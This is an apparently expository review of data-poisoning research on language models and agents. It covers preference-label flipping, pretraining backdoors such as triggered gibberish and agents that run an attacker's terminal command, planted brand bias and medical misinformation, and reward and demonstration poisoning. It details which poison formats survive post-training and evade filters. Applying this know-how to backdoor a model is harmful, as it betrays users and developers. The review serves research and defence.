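Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs themselves. If $\pi(a)$ is the probability the model gives to an answer and $\pi_0(a)$ its probability before this stage, the loss for a pair in which $a$ won is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right)$$

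where $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. A flipped pair now directly raises the probability of the harmful answer relative to the harmless one, whether or not the model would ever have written it.

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reported that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs could corrupt a model trained with DPO, compared with at least 4% when training used a reward model. To reach 0.5%, their attacker first trained a model on clean data and used it to pick the most influential pairs. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO also needed 4–5%. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models tested, so an outsider would struggle to find them. Rando and Tramèr had found that picking the most harmful pairs hardly helped against a reward model.

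Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, compared the two routes more directly, using random pairs for both.

| Study | Training route | Choice of pairs | Share poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, then PPO | Random | 5% | Backdoor in the final model |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Reward model, then PPO | Random | 5% | Almost no effect |
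| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Random | 4–5% | Clearly more harmful answers |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Selected using the model | 0.5% | Similar to 4–5% at random |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | Random | 2% | 100% attack success |

The studies used different models and measures of harm, so small differences between rows mean little. The first two rows seem to conflict, possibly because Rando and Tramèr also used the poisoned data in the fine-tuning before the reward model, although they state that the attack works without this. Sanderson and colleagues kept the stages separate and found that poisoned ratings failed alone but worked in their larger models when the earlier fine-tuning answers also contained poison. It is unclear which model the failure at 5% belongs to, because they label it as their smallest model but elsewhere describe that model as resistant even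 to the combined attack.

Poisoning the answers alone also failed, because clean preference training of either kind brought the success rate back to almost zero, which would make a developer think the backdoor was gone. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples in fine-tuning and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100% success, while poisoning 1.5% of the pairs alone gave 92.8%. Sanderson and colleagues present these as equal amounts of poisoning, but the refusal set was much smaller. The combined attack used about 450 poisoned examples and the preference-only attack about 640, so combining the stages was more efficient than the percentages suggest.

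All these attacks use a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that without one, even well-chosen flips had to cover 25% of the pairs to match the effect of flipping half of them at random. The trigger can be a tone instead of a fixed phrase. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference backdoor that responds to an angry tone in violent requests.

### The fewest flips for a chosen outcome

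Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few labels an attacker needs to flip to produce a particular reward model. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of $n$ features. Each column of a matrix $\Phi$ is the difference between the two answers' features in one of $N$ pairs, and $\theta$ lists the probability that each pair's label favours the first answer. The labels affect which reward model minimises the loss only through $\Phi\theta$, which has $n$ entries. When there are many more pairs than features, many different sets of labels therefore give the same reward model.

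The attacker can start from any successful attack, with labels $\theta_A$ in place of the original $\theta_O$, and look for the smallest change $\zeta$ that has the same effect:

$$\min_{\zeta} \|\zeta\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi(\theta_A - \theta_O)$$

with every changed probability still between 0 and 1. For example, with a single feature, flipping one pair whose answers differ by 2 does the same as flipping two pairs whose answers differ by 1. A standard linear-programming solver can find the cheapest combination.

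Kusaka and colleagues applied this method to an attack that flipped 5% of labels to make models write longer answers. It reduced the number of flips by 8–13% on a dataset of 74,000 pairs and by 20–30% on one of 161,000. It made no difference on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, because the 80% used for training contained fewer pairs than any of the models had features. The attack with fewer flips was sometimes weaker. In one model trained on the largest dataset, the increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%. The theory also assumes that the attacker can change labels by fractions and see the whole dataset, which an ordinary annotator can't do. Even with the reduction, the attack in these tests still had to flip at least 3.5% of the labels.

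Adding new preference pairs may take an attacker more effort than flipping existing ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical result that an attacker who can only add pairs may need a large number of them.

The same geometry suggests a defence. In a simplified DPO model, let $v$ be the difference between the features of the winning and losing answers, and $z$ the quantity inside $\sigma$. The pair's gradient is $\beta(\sigma(z)-1)v$, and flipping the label changes it to $\beta\sigma(z)v$. The difference is $\beta v$ whatever the model's parameters, so a developer can calculate before training how much harm each possible flip could do. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) delete the $K$ pairs with the largest possible effect, where $K$ is the most flips the developer expects, or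 give such pairs less weight. This limits the damage without identifying any attacker, but the deleted pairs are those whose answers differ most, and most of them may be honestly labelled. The method's guarantees hold only for the simplified model.

### What is known about real annotators

The attack studies described here simulated malicious annotators by editing existing datasets. None measured how many people in a real workforce would collude or how often a developer would catch them. Jha and colleagues argue that colluders could go unnoticed because paid labels are already noisy, which is plausible but untested.

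ImageNet's labels came from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anonymous workers do small tasks for pay. According to Rando and Tramèr, whoever wrote a prompt in Anthropic's harmlessness data also ranked the two answers to it. Annotators agreed fairly little, so an odd ranking is weak evidence of tampering. The prompts were supposed to be harmful, so a filter for harmful requests would not single out an attacker's prompts.

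In that arrangement, 5% of the annotators could poison 5% of the pairs, the share that Rando and Tramèr needed for their attack. They assumed that nobody checks the rankings and that the developer reuses the same prompts for reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's published method did. Kusaka and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that an annotator can change only the ranking, which would rule out adding a trigger to the prompt.

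Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. This could help a lot. If the second person is chosen at random, colluders who make up 5% of the workforce would still write 5% of the prompts, but they would rank only a twentieth of those, or 0.25% of the dataset. The other 4.75% would contain the trigger but be ranked honestly, so for every poisoned pair, 19 honest ones would train the model to ignore the trigger.

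## Poisoning the text that language models are first trained on

A developer can choose its annotators and check their work, but nobody can read all the web text used for pretraining. An attacker who gets poisoned text into that corpus may still fail. The corpus is so large that the poisoned text may be too small a share of it to affect the model. The developer will also post-train the model on data the attacker can't reach, which may undo any effect the poisoned text had.

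### Four attacks at one token in a thousand

Pretraining is expensive, so early studies of poisoning in language models mostly targeted later stages of training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to track the effects of poisoned pretraining data through to a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then post-trained every model on clean answers and clean preference pairs.

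The poison consisted of invented chats between a user and an assistant. An outsider wouldn't know how the developer marks the turns of a conversation, so Zhang and colleagues used the formats of five existing chatbots but not the format of the model under attack.

| Goal | What the planted chats showed | Trigger | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Random characters as the answer | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
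| Prompt theft | The assistant repeating its prompt word for word | Yes | Larger models leaked more than under a hand-written attack |
| Harmful compliance | Answers to harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in harmful answers |
| Biased comparisons | One product always beating its rival, or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

The third attack failed. When the trigger was present, the models often wrote incoherent text instead of refusing or complying, so post-training had not removed every trace of the poison. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their models were too weak to learn the full behaviour.

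They also repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after post-training.

Because every model trained on the same amount of text, these experiments could not show whether the attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned tokens or their number. The distinction matters in practice because 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could supply that much by editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot. By their figures, this would mean replacing over 2% of Wikipedia's text at once.

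### 250 documents in a corpus of any size

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues separated the two explanations by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given computing budget. The smallest model saw 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of data, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with three random seeds each, training 72 models in total.

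Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations. At a rise of 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

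The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Charts from Anthropic, which took part in the study, show this rise as about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 520 for the other three. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

The number 250 was the next one tested after 100, so it is not a measured minimum. The two largest models began to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so their threshold may be only a little above 100. The smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250.

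The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in the runs on half and double the usual text. These runs are the clearest evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training text, because they change the amount of clean data without changing the model. The regression with a fixed penalty would predict this result, since ordinary text almost never contains the trigger and so can't dilute its effect.

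### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an easy target because the model only has to stop writing sensibly. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained a model to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. They started from a published, half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining with poisoned examples mixed in. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

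How the poisoned examples were spread across training made some difference. Training processes examples in batches and updates the model once per batch. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. If so, text added to a single page might do less than the same text spread over many pages, because it would all arrive in a few updates. This qualifies Anthropic's remark that an attacker with one guaranteed page in the corpus could make that page longer.

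Training on clean text first did not protect the model. Pythia's full pretraining run has 143,000 batches, and the researchers tried poisoning it after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000. In each case, four fully poisoned batches were enough to give the attack a high success rate.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. In one experiment they trained Llama 3.1, an open chatbot with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The success rate for $k$ poisoned examples in a training set of $n$ was close to

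$$0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas might fit as well, but the weak dependence on $n$ is clear in the data. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, it switched languages in over 80% of tests, whether the set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

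The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only for given training settings. In the 1,000-example set, raising the learning rate (the size of each update) sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. An attacker who only supplies data can't choose that setting and probably won't know it.

### How clean training wears a backdoor down

Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates. Three models that started near 100% lost the backdoor at different speeds, depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. The researchers could not explain why some lost it faster than others.

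Pretraining on clean data after the poisoning also made one backdoor more precise. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. A little clean training mostly stopped this while the real trigger still worked, so a user would have been less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

More specific training removed the backdoor much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. The attack's success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 of these examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This test favours the defender, because a real developer would not know which behaviour to train against.

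Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training, and the fine-tuning test suggests that the poison does not survive it. Their 250-document result applies to models that have only been pretrained. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites them as showing that poison survives post-training.

### Agents that run an attacker's command

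In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make a finished agent take a harmful action. Their agents turn a user's request into terminal commands, and the backdoor makes them issue the attacker's command instead.

They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Post-training used no poisoned data and had three stages. The first used written examples, about half of them terminal tasks. The second used preference pairs about safety, and the third was reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks that a program could grade.

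One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company might type without any help from the attacker. The table gives success rates in percent after all three stages, averaged over three training runs. An attack over 32 tries counts as a success if the agent issues the command at least once.

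| Parameters | Ordinary text, 32 tries | Ordinary text, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try figure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for ordinary text, but repetition helps less with the rare string. In one run of the largest model, the rare string worked in 4.0% of single tries. If it had been equally likely to work on every request, 32 tries would have produced at least one success on 73% of requests. The actual figure was 20%, so the backdoor worked repeatedly on some requests and almost never on the rest.

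Results also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. With ordinary text, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models differed only in their random seeds, but their 32-try success rates ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Post-training made this backdoor stronger. In the largest model, ordinary text worked on 30.2% of requests after pretraining and 92.0% after the first stage of post-training. The later stages hardly changed the rate. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the developer's clean examples, which they say taught the model the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. The model had already learned the association in pretraining, by their account, but not that format.

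The backdoor rarely activated without its trigger. On a standard set of terminal tasks, the post-trained models never issued the attacker's command. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, they issued it in at most 0.06% of tries. The ordinary-text trigger worked just as well with file paths that had not appeared in the poisoned data.

The two triggers were tested with different kinds of requests, which may explain part of the gap in the table between 92.7% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues put the file paths into requests to install or set something up, for which a command like the attacker's is a natural answer. They put the rare string into unrelated tasks, such as listing files, and removed any that involved downloading or installing. They also report no controls that used setup requests with other companies' paths, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's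 name.

### Why stating a rule worked better than showing it

Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two ways. Some documents were dialogues in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command, much like the chats Zhang and colleagues had used. Others were changelogs, forum answers, manual pages and similar texts containing a passing statement that the trigger calls for the command. The figures in the table come from these statements. When the trigger was ordinary text, the largest model's 32-try success rate was 3.2% with dialogues and 92.7% with statements. When it was the rare string, the rates were 0.0% and 10.5%.

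Their explanation is that the model learns to imitate a reply from a poisoned dialogue, and post-training then supplies many thousands of clean dialogues with different replies. The model learns a supposed fact from a poisoned statement, and can use it in formats absent from the poison. Clean post-training trains the agent to use its tools but contains nothing to correct the false fact. Hu and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on "synthetic document fine-tuning", in which models trained on documents that assert something then act as if it were true.

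This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The statements worked better than the dialogues, but they were also more varied, with 50 writing styles compared to 20. Dialogues can also be effective, since they were enough to make Zhang and colleagues' chatbots produce gibberish after post-training.

A developer could search a corpus for text laid out as a conversation with an assistant, but that search would miss the more effective poison, which looks like ordinary technical writing.

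### How far half a million tokens go

Hu and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for the rare string in their largest model. The lowest rate, 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, is 500,000 tokens. This is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but the outcomes were very different.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned tokens | All training tokens | Model tested | Result |
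|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 100,000 | 100 billion | Post-trained | No clear effect |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 168,000 | 6–260 billion | Pretrained | Failed at every size |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 420,000 | 6–260 billion | Pretrained | Worked at every size |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 1 million | 100 billion | Post-trained | Clear effect |
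| Hu and colleagues | Command | 500,000 | 100 billion | Post-trained | 1.4% in 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues | Command | 10 million | 100 billion | Post-trained | 0.8% in 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues | Command | 100 million | 100 billion | Post-trained | 20.0% in 32 tries |

Both gibberish studies put the threshold somewhere between 100,000 and a million tokens of poison, even though one measured pretrained models and the other finished chatbots. Getting an agent to issue a command chosen by the attacker took far more. With 500,000 tokens, the agent issued it in only 0.07% of single tries. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, but the 0.07% comes from a single training run. In the run with 20 times as much poison, the agent issued the command slightly less often, so neither small figure is reliable.

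Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, which gave 0.0% in every model they tested. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because their documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each. Together they contain only about 50,000 tokens, fewer than in the 100 documents that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. With 2,500 documents, the ordinary-text trigger didn't work in the two smaller models either.

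It is not yet known whether poisoning an agent depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 rare-string documents into corpora that grew with the model. The 32-try success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. They did only one run per size and found no consistent trend, so the results don't show which matters. Anthropic had warned in 2025 that the number of documents needed might not stay constant for more complex behaviours.

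The trend with model size is also too limited to support many conclusions about the leading commercial models. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, attack success rose steadily with model size up to 4 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable. But many developers now add a phase of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on poisoning is unknown.

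### Brand preferences that mostly faded

Graf and colleagues, whose July 2026 study traced comments from web pages into a training corpus, also trained models on this kind of poison. For each of three pairs of companies, they wrote 60 short question-and-answer texts, always favouring the same company in the pair. They put 40 of each set into the pretraining data and kept the other 20 for testing. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter.

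After pretraining and again after clean fine-tuning, they measured how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over an unpoisoned model, in percentage points, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
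| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference and the two largest kept less than 15%. With only 20 test texts per pair of companies, an increase of one to three points may be noise.

Cutting the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 0.001% made surprisingly little difference. At the lower rate, the largest model's preference rose by 11.2 points after pretraining, more than half the increase at the higher rate. After fine-tuning, the increase was 2.3 points, almost the same as at the higher rate.

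The first version of the texts carried labels for a user and an assistant, which a filter could find easily. Graf and colleagues also tried generic question-and-answer labels and no labels at all. All three versions worked about equally well in pretrained models, but the texts without labels had no effect (−0.3 points) in the largest model after fine-tuning.

### False medical claims

A study of medical misinformation that Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 suggests that planted claims don't always fade. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with some 2,000 AI-written articles containing vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The attack used no trigger, so any user who asked about the subject could have received a false answer. According to TechSpot, neither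 instruction tuning nor careful prompting undid the damage, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks.

According to NYU Langone, the hospital where the researchers work, an attacker might hide such articles in a web page's code, where visitors won't see them but a crawler may collect them. The team also built a check that compares a model's medical statements with a database of established relationships. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that the check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and that about one in five of the answers it flagged was a false alarm.

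Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so they assumed that success depends on the proportion of text that is poisoned. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents instead, as it did for gibberish, the attack would need far fewer articles. But the proportion may well matter more here, because ordinary medical text contradicts false claims about vaccines, whereas hardly any ordinary text contains an invented trigger.

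### Why some planted behaviour survives

Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with model size and survived post-training, while Graf and colleagues' brand preferences faded, especially in the larger models. The amount of poison probably doesn't explain this difference. Both studies used a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and Graf and colleagues found about the same small effect after fine-tuning when they used only 0.001%. Their larger models also trained on more poison than the smaller ones but retained less of its effect.

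The scoring explains some of the difference. One success in 32 tries is a generous standard, and the single-try success rate was only 10.9% at 1.7 billion parameters, close to the size of Graf and colleagues' largest model. But the single-try rate also rises with model size, so the scoring does not explain the opposite trends.

The lack of a trigger doesn't fit the evidence well either, though it looks like a better explanation for why the preferences faded. Ordinary web text contains many opinions about Boeing and Airbus, which compete with the planted ones, and very little that competes with a trigger. But the preferences were strong after pretraining, when the model had already been trained on that text. They faded during fine-tuning on general chat and safety examples, which probably contained little about aircraft makers. The biased comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' study and the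 medical misinformation also had no trigger, and both lasted through later training.

Another possibility is that post-training removes only what it directly contradicts. Safety training overrode harmful compliance, and English answers to German questions removed the language switch, but nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean data trained the agent not to issue the attacker's command. This would explain most of the results, but again not the brand preferences.

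The remaining explanation is that the poisoned texts differed in variety. At the highest rate, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 different documents. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts per pair of companies, so each text would have had to appear roughly 26,000 times to fill 0.1% of the largest model's corpus. A preference learned from so few wordings may be tied to them, and may weaken when fine-tuning moves the model to a new chat format. This is close to Hu and colleagues' own account of why statements outlasted dialogues, and it seems the most likely of these explanations, though it doesn't explain why larger models would lose more. Neither study tested it directly by planting the same brand preference through thousands of varied documents and running the models through both post-training recipes.

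### Poison that never contains the chosen output

In all these attacks, the poison contains the behaviour it is meant to teach, so a developer who knew what to look for could search the corpus for it. But in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to connect a secret prompt with a secret response, both made of random tokens, without including either sequence in the training data.

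They used gradient matching, the method from *Witches' Brew*, with the secret pair in place of the mislabelled target image. If $x$ is the secret prompt, $y$ the response and $p$ a poisoned text, the attacker chooses $p$ to maximise

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(y \mid x),\; \nabla_\theta L(p)\big)$$

An attacker can make a pixel slightly lighter or darker, but can't change one word into another by small steps. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore replaced each token of the poisoned text with adjustable probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and fed the model the average of the token vectors, weighted by those probabilities. They adjusted the probabilities to raise the cosine, then sampled actual tokens from them.

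In one experiment, the researchers computed the poison for four secrets on their own model, then trained a new one with 360 million parameters from a different random start. The poison made up 0.003% of the new model's training tokens. They checked whether each secret response, here a single token, was among the model's most probable next tokens after the secret prompt. An unpoisoned model would match the responses this well by chance about once in $10^{14}$ cases. A cruder method, which scattered pairs of tokens from the prompt and response through random text, gave a weaker result of one in $10^{4}$. Placing the secrets openly in the corpus worked best.

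These tiny probabilities make the attack look stronger than it is. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so the chance that four random tokens would all be among an unpoisoned model's top 20 predictions is

$$\left(\frac{20}{49{,}136}\right)^4 \approx 3 \times 10^{-14}$$

A result like that makes it nearly certain that the model trained on the poison, but the model may still rank 19 other tokens above the secret one and rarely write it. Bouaziz and colleagues designed the method for dataset owners who want to find out whether somebody has trained a model on their data. These owners can look for the secret token on the many services that show a model's most probable tokens.

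An attacker who wanted the model to write the response would need a stronger effect, and would also have to know the victim's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the design of its model. The poisoned texts are sequences of optimised tokens that need not read like normal language. Rewriting the corpus removed nearly all the random characters in Graf and colleagues' test, and it would probably remove most of these sequences too.

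## Poisoning recorded decisions and rewards

A log of past decisions gives an attacker more to corrupt than a labelled image or a web page does. Each record usually holds the situation a system was in (its state), the action it took, the reward it received (a number that scores the immediate result) and the state that followed. A trajectory is a series of these records from the start of a task to its end.

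Reinforcement learning looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that earns as much reward as possible over time. An online learner does this by trial and error, while an offline learner uses only a fixed log that somebody collected earlier. Offline learning suits tasks such as driving or medical treatment, where experimenting is dangerous or expensive.

A false record is hard for an offline learner to correct because the learner can't test the recorded action. Suppose a log falsely records that a car accelerated at a red light and earned a high reward. An online learner trained on this record would try the action, probably in a simulator, and receive a penalty. An offline learner can only compare the record with others of the same action in similar states. A log of competent driving contains hardly any such records, so those that would correct the false one are likely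 to be missing.

### How far the rewards must move

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, looked for the smallest change to logged rewards that makes a learner adopt the attacker's policy. Their learner averages the logged rewards for each action $a$ in each state $s$ to get $\hat R(s,a)$, and uses the same log to estimate the probability of each next state, $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$. It then calculates each action's long-term value $Q(s,a)$, which is the immediate reward plus the expected later rewards, each multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for every step of delay. In each state, it picks the action with the highest value.

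Let $r^0$ be the original rewards, $r$ the altered ones and $\pi^\dagger$ the attacker's policy. The attacker solves

$$\min_{r}\; \|r - r^0\|_\alpha$$

subject to

$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, Q(s', \pi^\dagger(s'))$$

$$Q(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + m \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every other action } a$$

The inequality requires the attacker's action to beat every other action by a margin $m$ in every state. The attacker also chooses how to measure the size of the change. Setting $\alpha = 2$ gives the square root of the summed squared changes, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the sum of the absolute changes. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best attack, which was not possible for the classifier that Costa and colleagues studied.

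The simplest case has one state and two actions. Suppose the log has 90 records of action A, with an average reward of 1.0, and 10 records of action B, with an average of 0.6. Both actions lead back to the same state, so their future rewards are equal. To make B's average 0.1 higher than A's, the attacker has to shift the two averages by 0.5 relative to each other.

Ma and colleagues proved that some optimal attack shifts all rewards for the same state and action by the same amount. The attacker can therefore lower every A reward by $x$ and raise every B reward by $y$, choosing them to minimise

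$$90x^2 + 10y^2 \quad \text{with} \quad x + y = 0.5$$

The answer is $x = 0.05$ and $y = 0.45$, which moves the averages to 0.95 and 1.05. In general, if the averages must move by $g$ and the log has $n_A$ and $n_B$ records of the two actions, the size of the change is

$$g\,\sqrt{\frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_A + n_B}}$$

or 1.5 in this case. With a thousand times as many records of A, it would rise only to 1.58. With ten times as many records of B, it would rise to 3.44. What protects the learner is honest evidence about the action the attacker prefers, and a log from a good policy tends to have little of it.

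If the attacker minimises the sum of the absolute changes instead, the optimal attack leaves A's rewards unchanged and adds 5 points in total to B's. All 5 points can go on one record, so the rest of the log stays the same, but a reward of 5.6 among values near 1 would be easy to spot.

### From one state to many

Ma and colleagues also proved that an attack on the rewards alone can make a learner with finitely many states and actions adopt any policy, as long as the log contains every action in every state at least once.

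In one of their tests, an agent learned to cross a small grid to a goal, and the attack made it take a different route. The change to the rewards had a size of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the rewards themselves. The change was larger near the start of the route, where rewards count for more. In another test, a simulated vehicle learned from 400 records to drive to a certain point. The attack sent it to a point one unit away by changing the rewards by 0.73, or 0.65% of their size.

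These figures are for an attacker who sees the whole log, knows the learning algorithm and can edit any reward. Someone who contributes a few trajectories to a shared dataset can do much less. Later attacks limited the change to each record. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this inefficient and instead sets one budget for changes across the whole dataset.

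Besides rewards, attackers can alter an agent's actions or what those actions lead to, as in earlier attacks listed in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) uses poisoned data to corrupt an agent's learned model of how its world works. If the reward comes from a model trained on preference ratings, an attacker can corrupt those ratings instead.

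### Triggers in recorded trajectories

In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in offline learners by changing only the dataset. The attacker could be anyone who publishes or maintains a shared log, and needs no access to the training process or the environment where the agent will work.

Gong and colleagues first trained an agent on the log to earn as little reward as possible. They then took a state from the log, added the trigger, replaced the action with the one this bad agent would choose, and gave it a reward higher than 75% of those in the dataset. They used the bad agent because adding the trigger to some states and lowering the recorded reward only discourages the actions in those records, without teaching the victim agent a particular bad one. Picking the lowest-scoring actions in the log doesn't work well either, because a reasonable policy usually produced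 them.

They tested the method on three simulated robots and a driving simulator, using public datasets and nine learning algorithms. For the robots, the trigger set three velocity readings to their median values, so no single reading looked unusual. For the car, the trigger was a white patch covering less than 1% of the camera image. They replaced 10% of the records in each dataset. The table gives averages over the nine algorithms.

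| Task | Records in the log | Loss without trigger | Loss with trigger | Gain from fine-tuning, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 2 million | 9.6% | 63.2% | 3.4% |
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | 1 million | 0.3% | 53.9% | 8.1% |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 1 million | 3.0% | 64.7% | −0.9% |
| Carla-Lane (car) | 100,000 | 0.7% | 47.4% | 1.2% |

Gong and colleagues got the losses in the fourth column by showing the trigger for 20 steps in a row, out of 1,000 for the robots and about 200 for the car. Showing it to the robots for 20 separate steps caused much smaller losses, of 13–28%. An agent can probably recover from one bad action more easily than from 20 in a row.

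Gong and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on the clean records they had removed earlier, for a tenth as long as the original training run, but this hardly helped. Those records did not contain the trigger, so training on them did little to change the agent's response to it.

The driving result is weaker than its average suggests. Six of the nine poisoned agents drove badly even without the trigger, scoring at most 221, compared with 440 for the best clean agent. Of the three that drove well, two lost about 36% of their performance when the trigger appeared and the third lost less than 10%. The poisoning rates were also high, from 10% to 40%, so the experiments don't show how little poison would be enough. The attacker also controls only when the agent fails, not exactly what it does instead.

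### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Many robots learn by behavioural cloning, which means imitating recorded demonstrations. It was one of the nine algorithms in the *BAFFLE* tests, and its performance fell by an average of 59.9% when the trigger appeared. Because behavioural cloning ignores rewards, the false rewards can't have caused this drop, and pairing the trigger with bad actions was enough. Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, also plant backdoors with simple edits to demonstrations that contain no rewards.

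*State Backdoor* (2026) attacks vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. It used 100 recordings of real robot arms for each of five tasks, such as opening a drawer. Its standard poisoning rate was 10%, or ten recordings per task.

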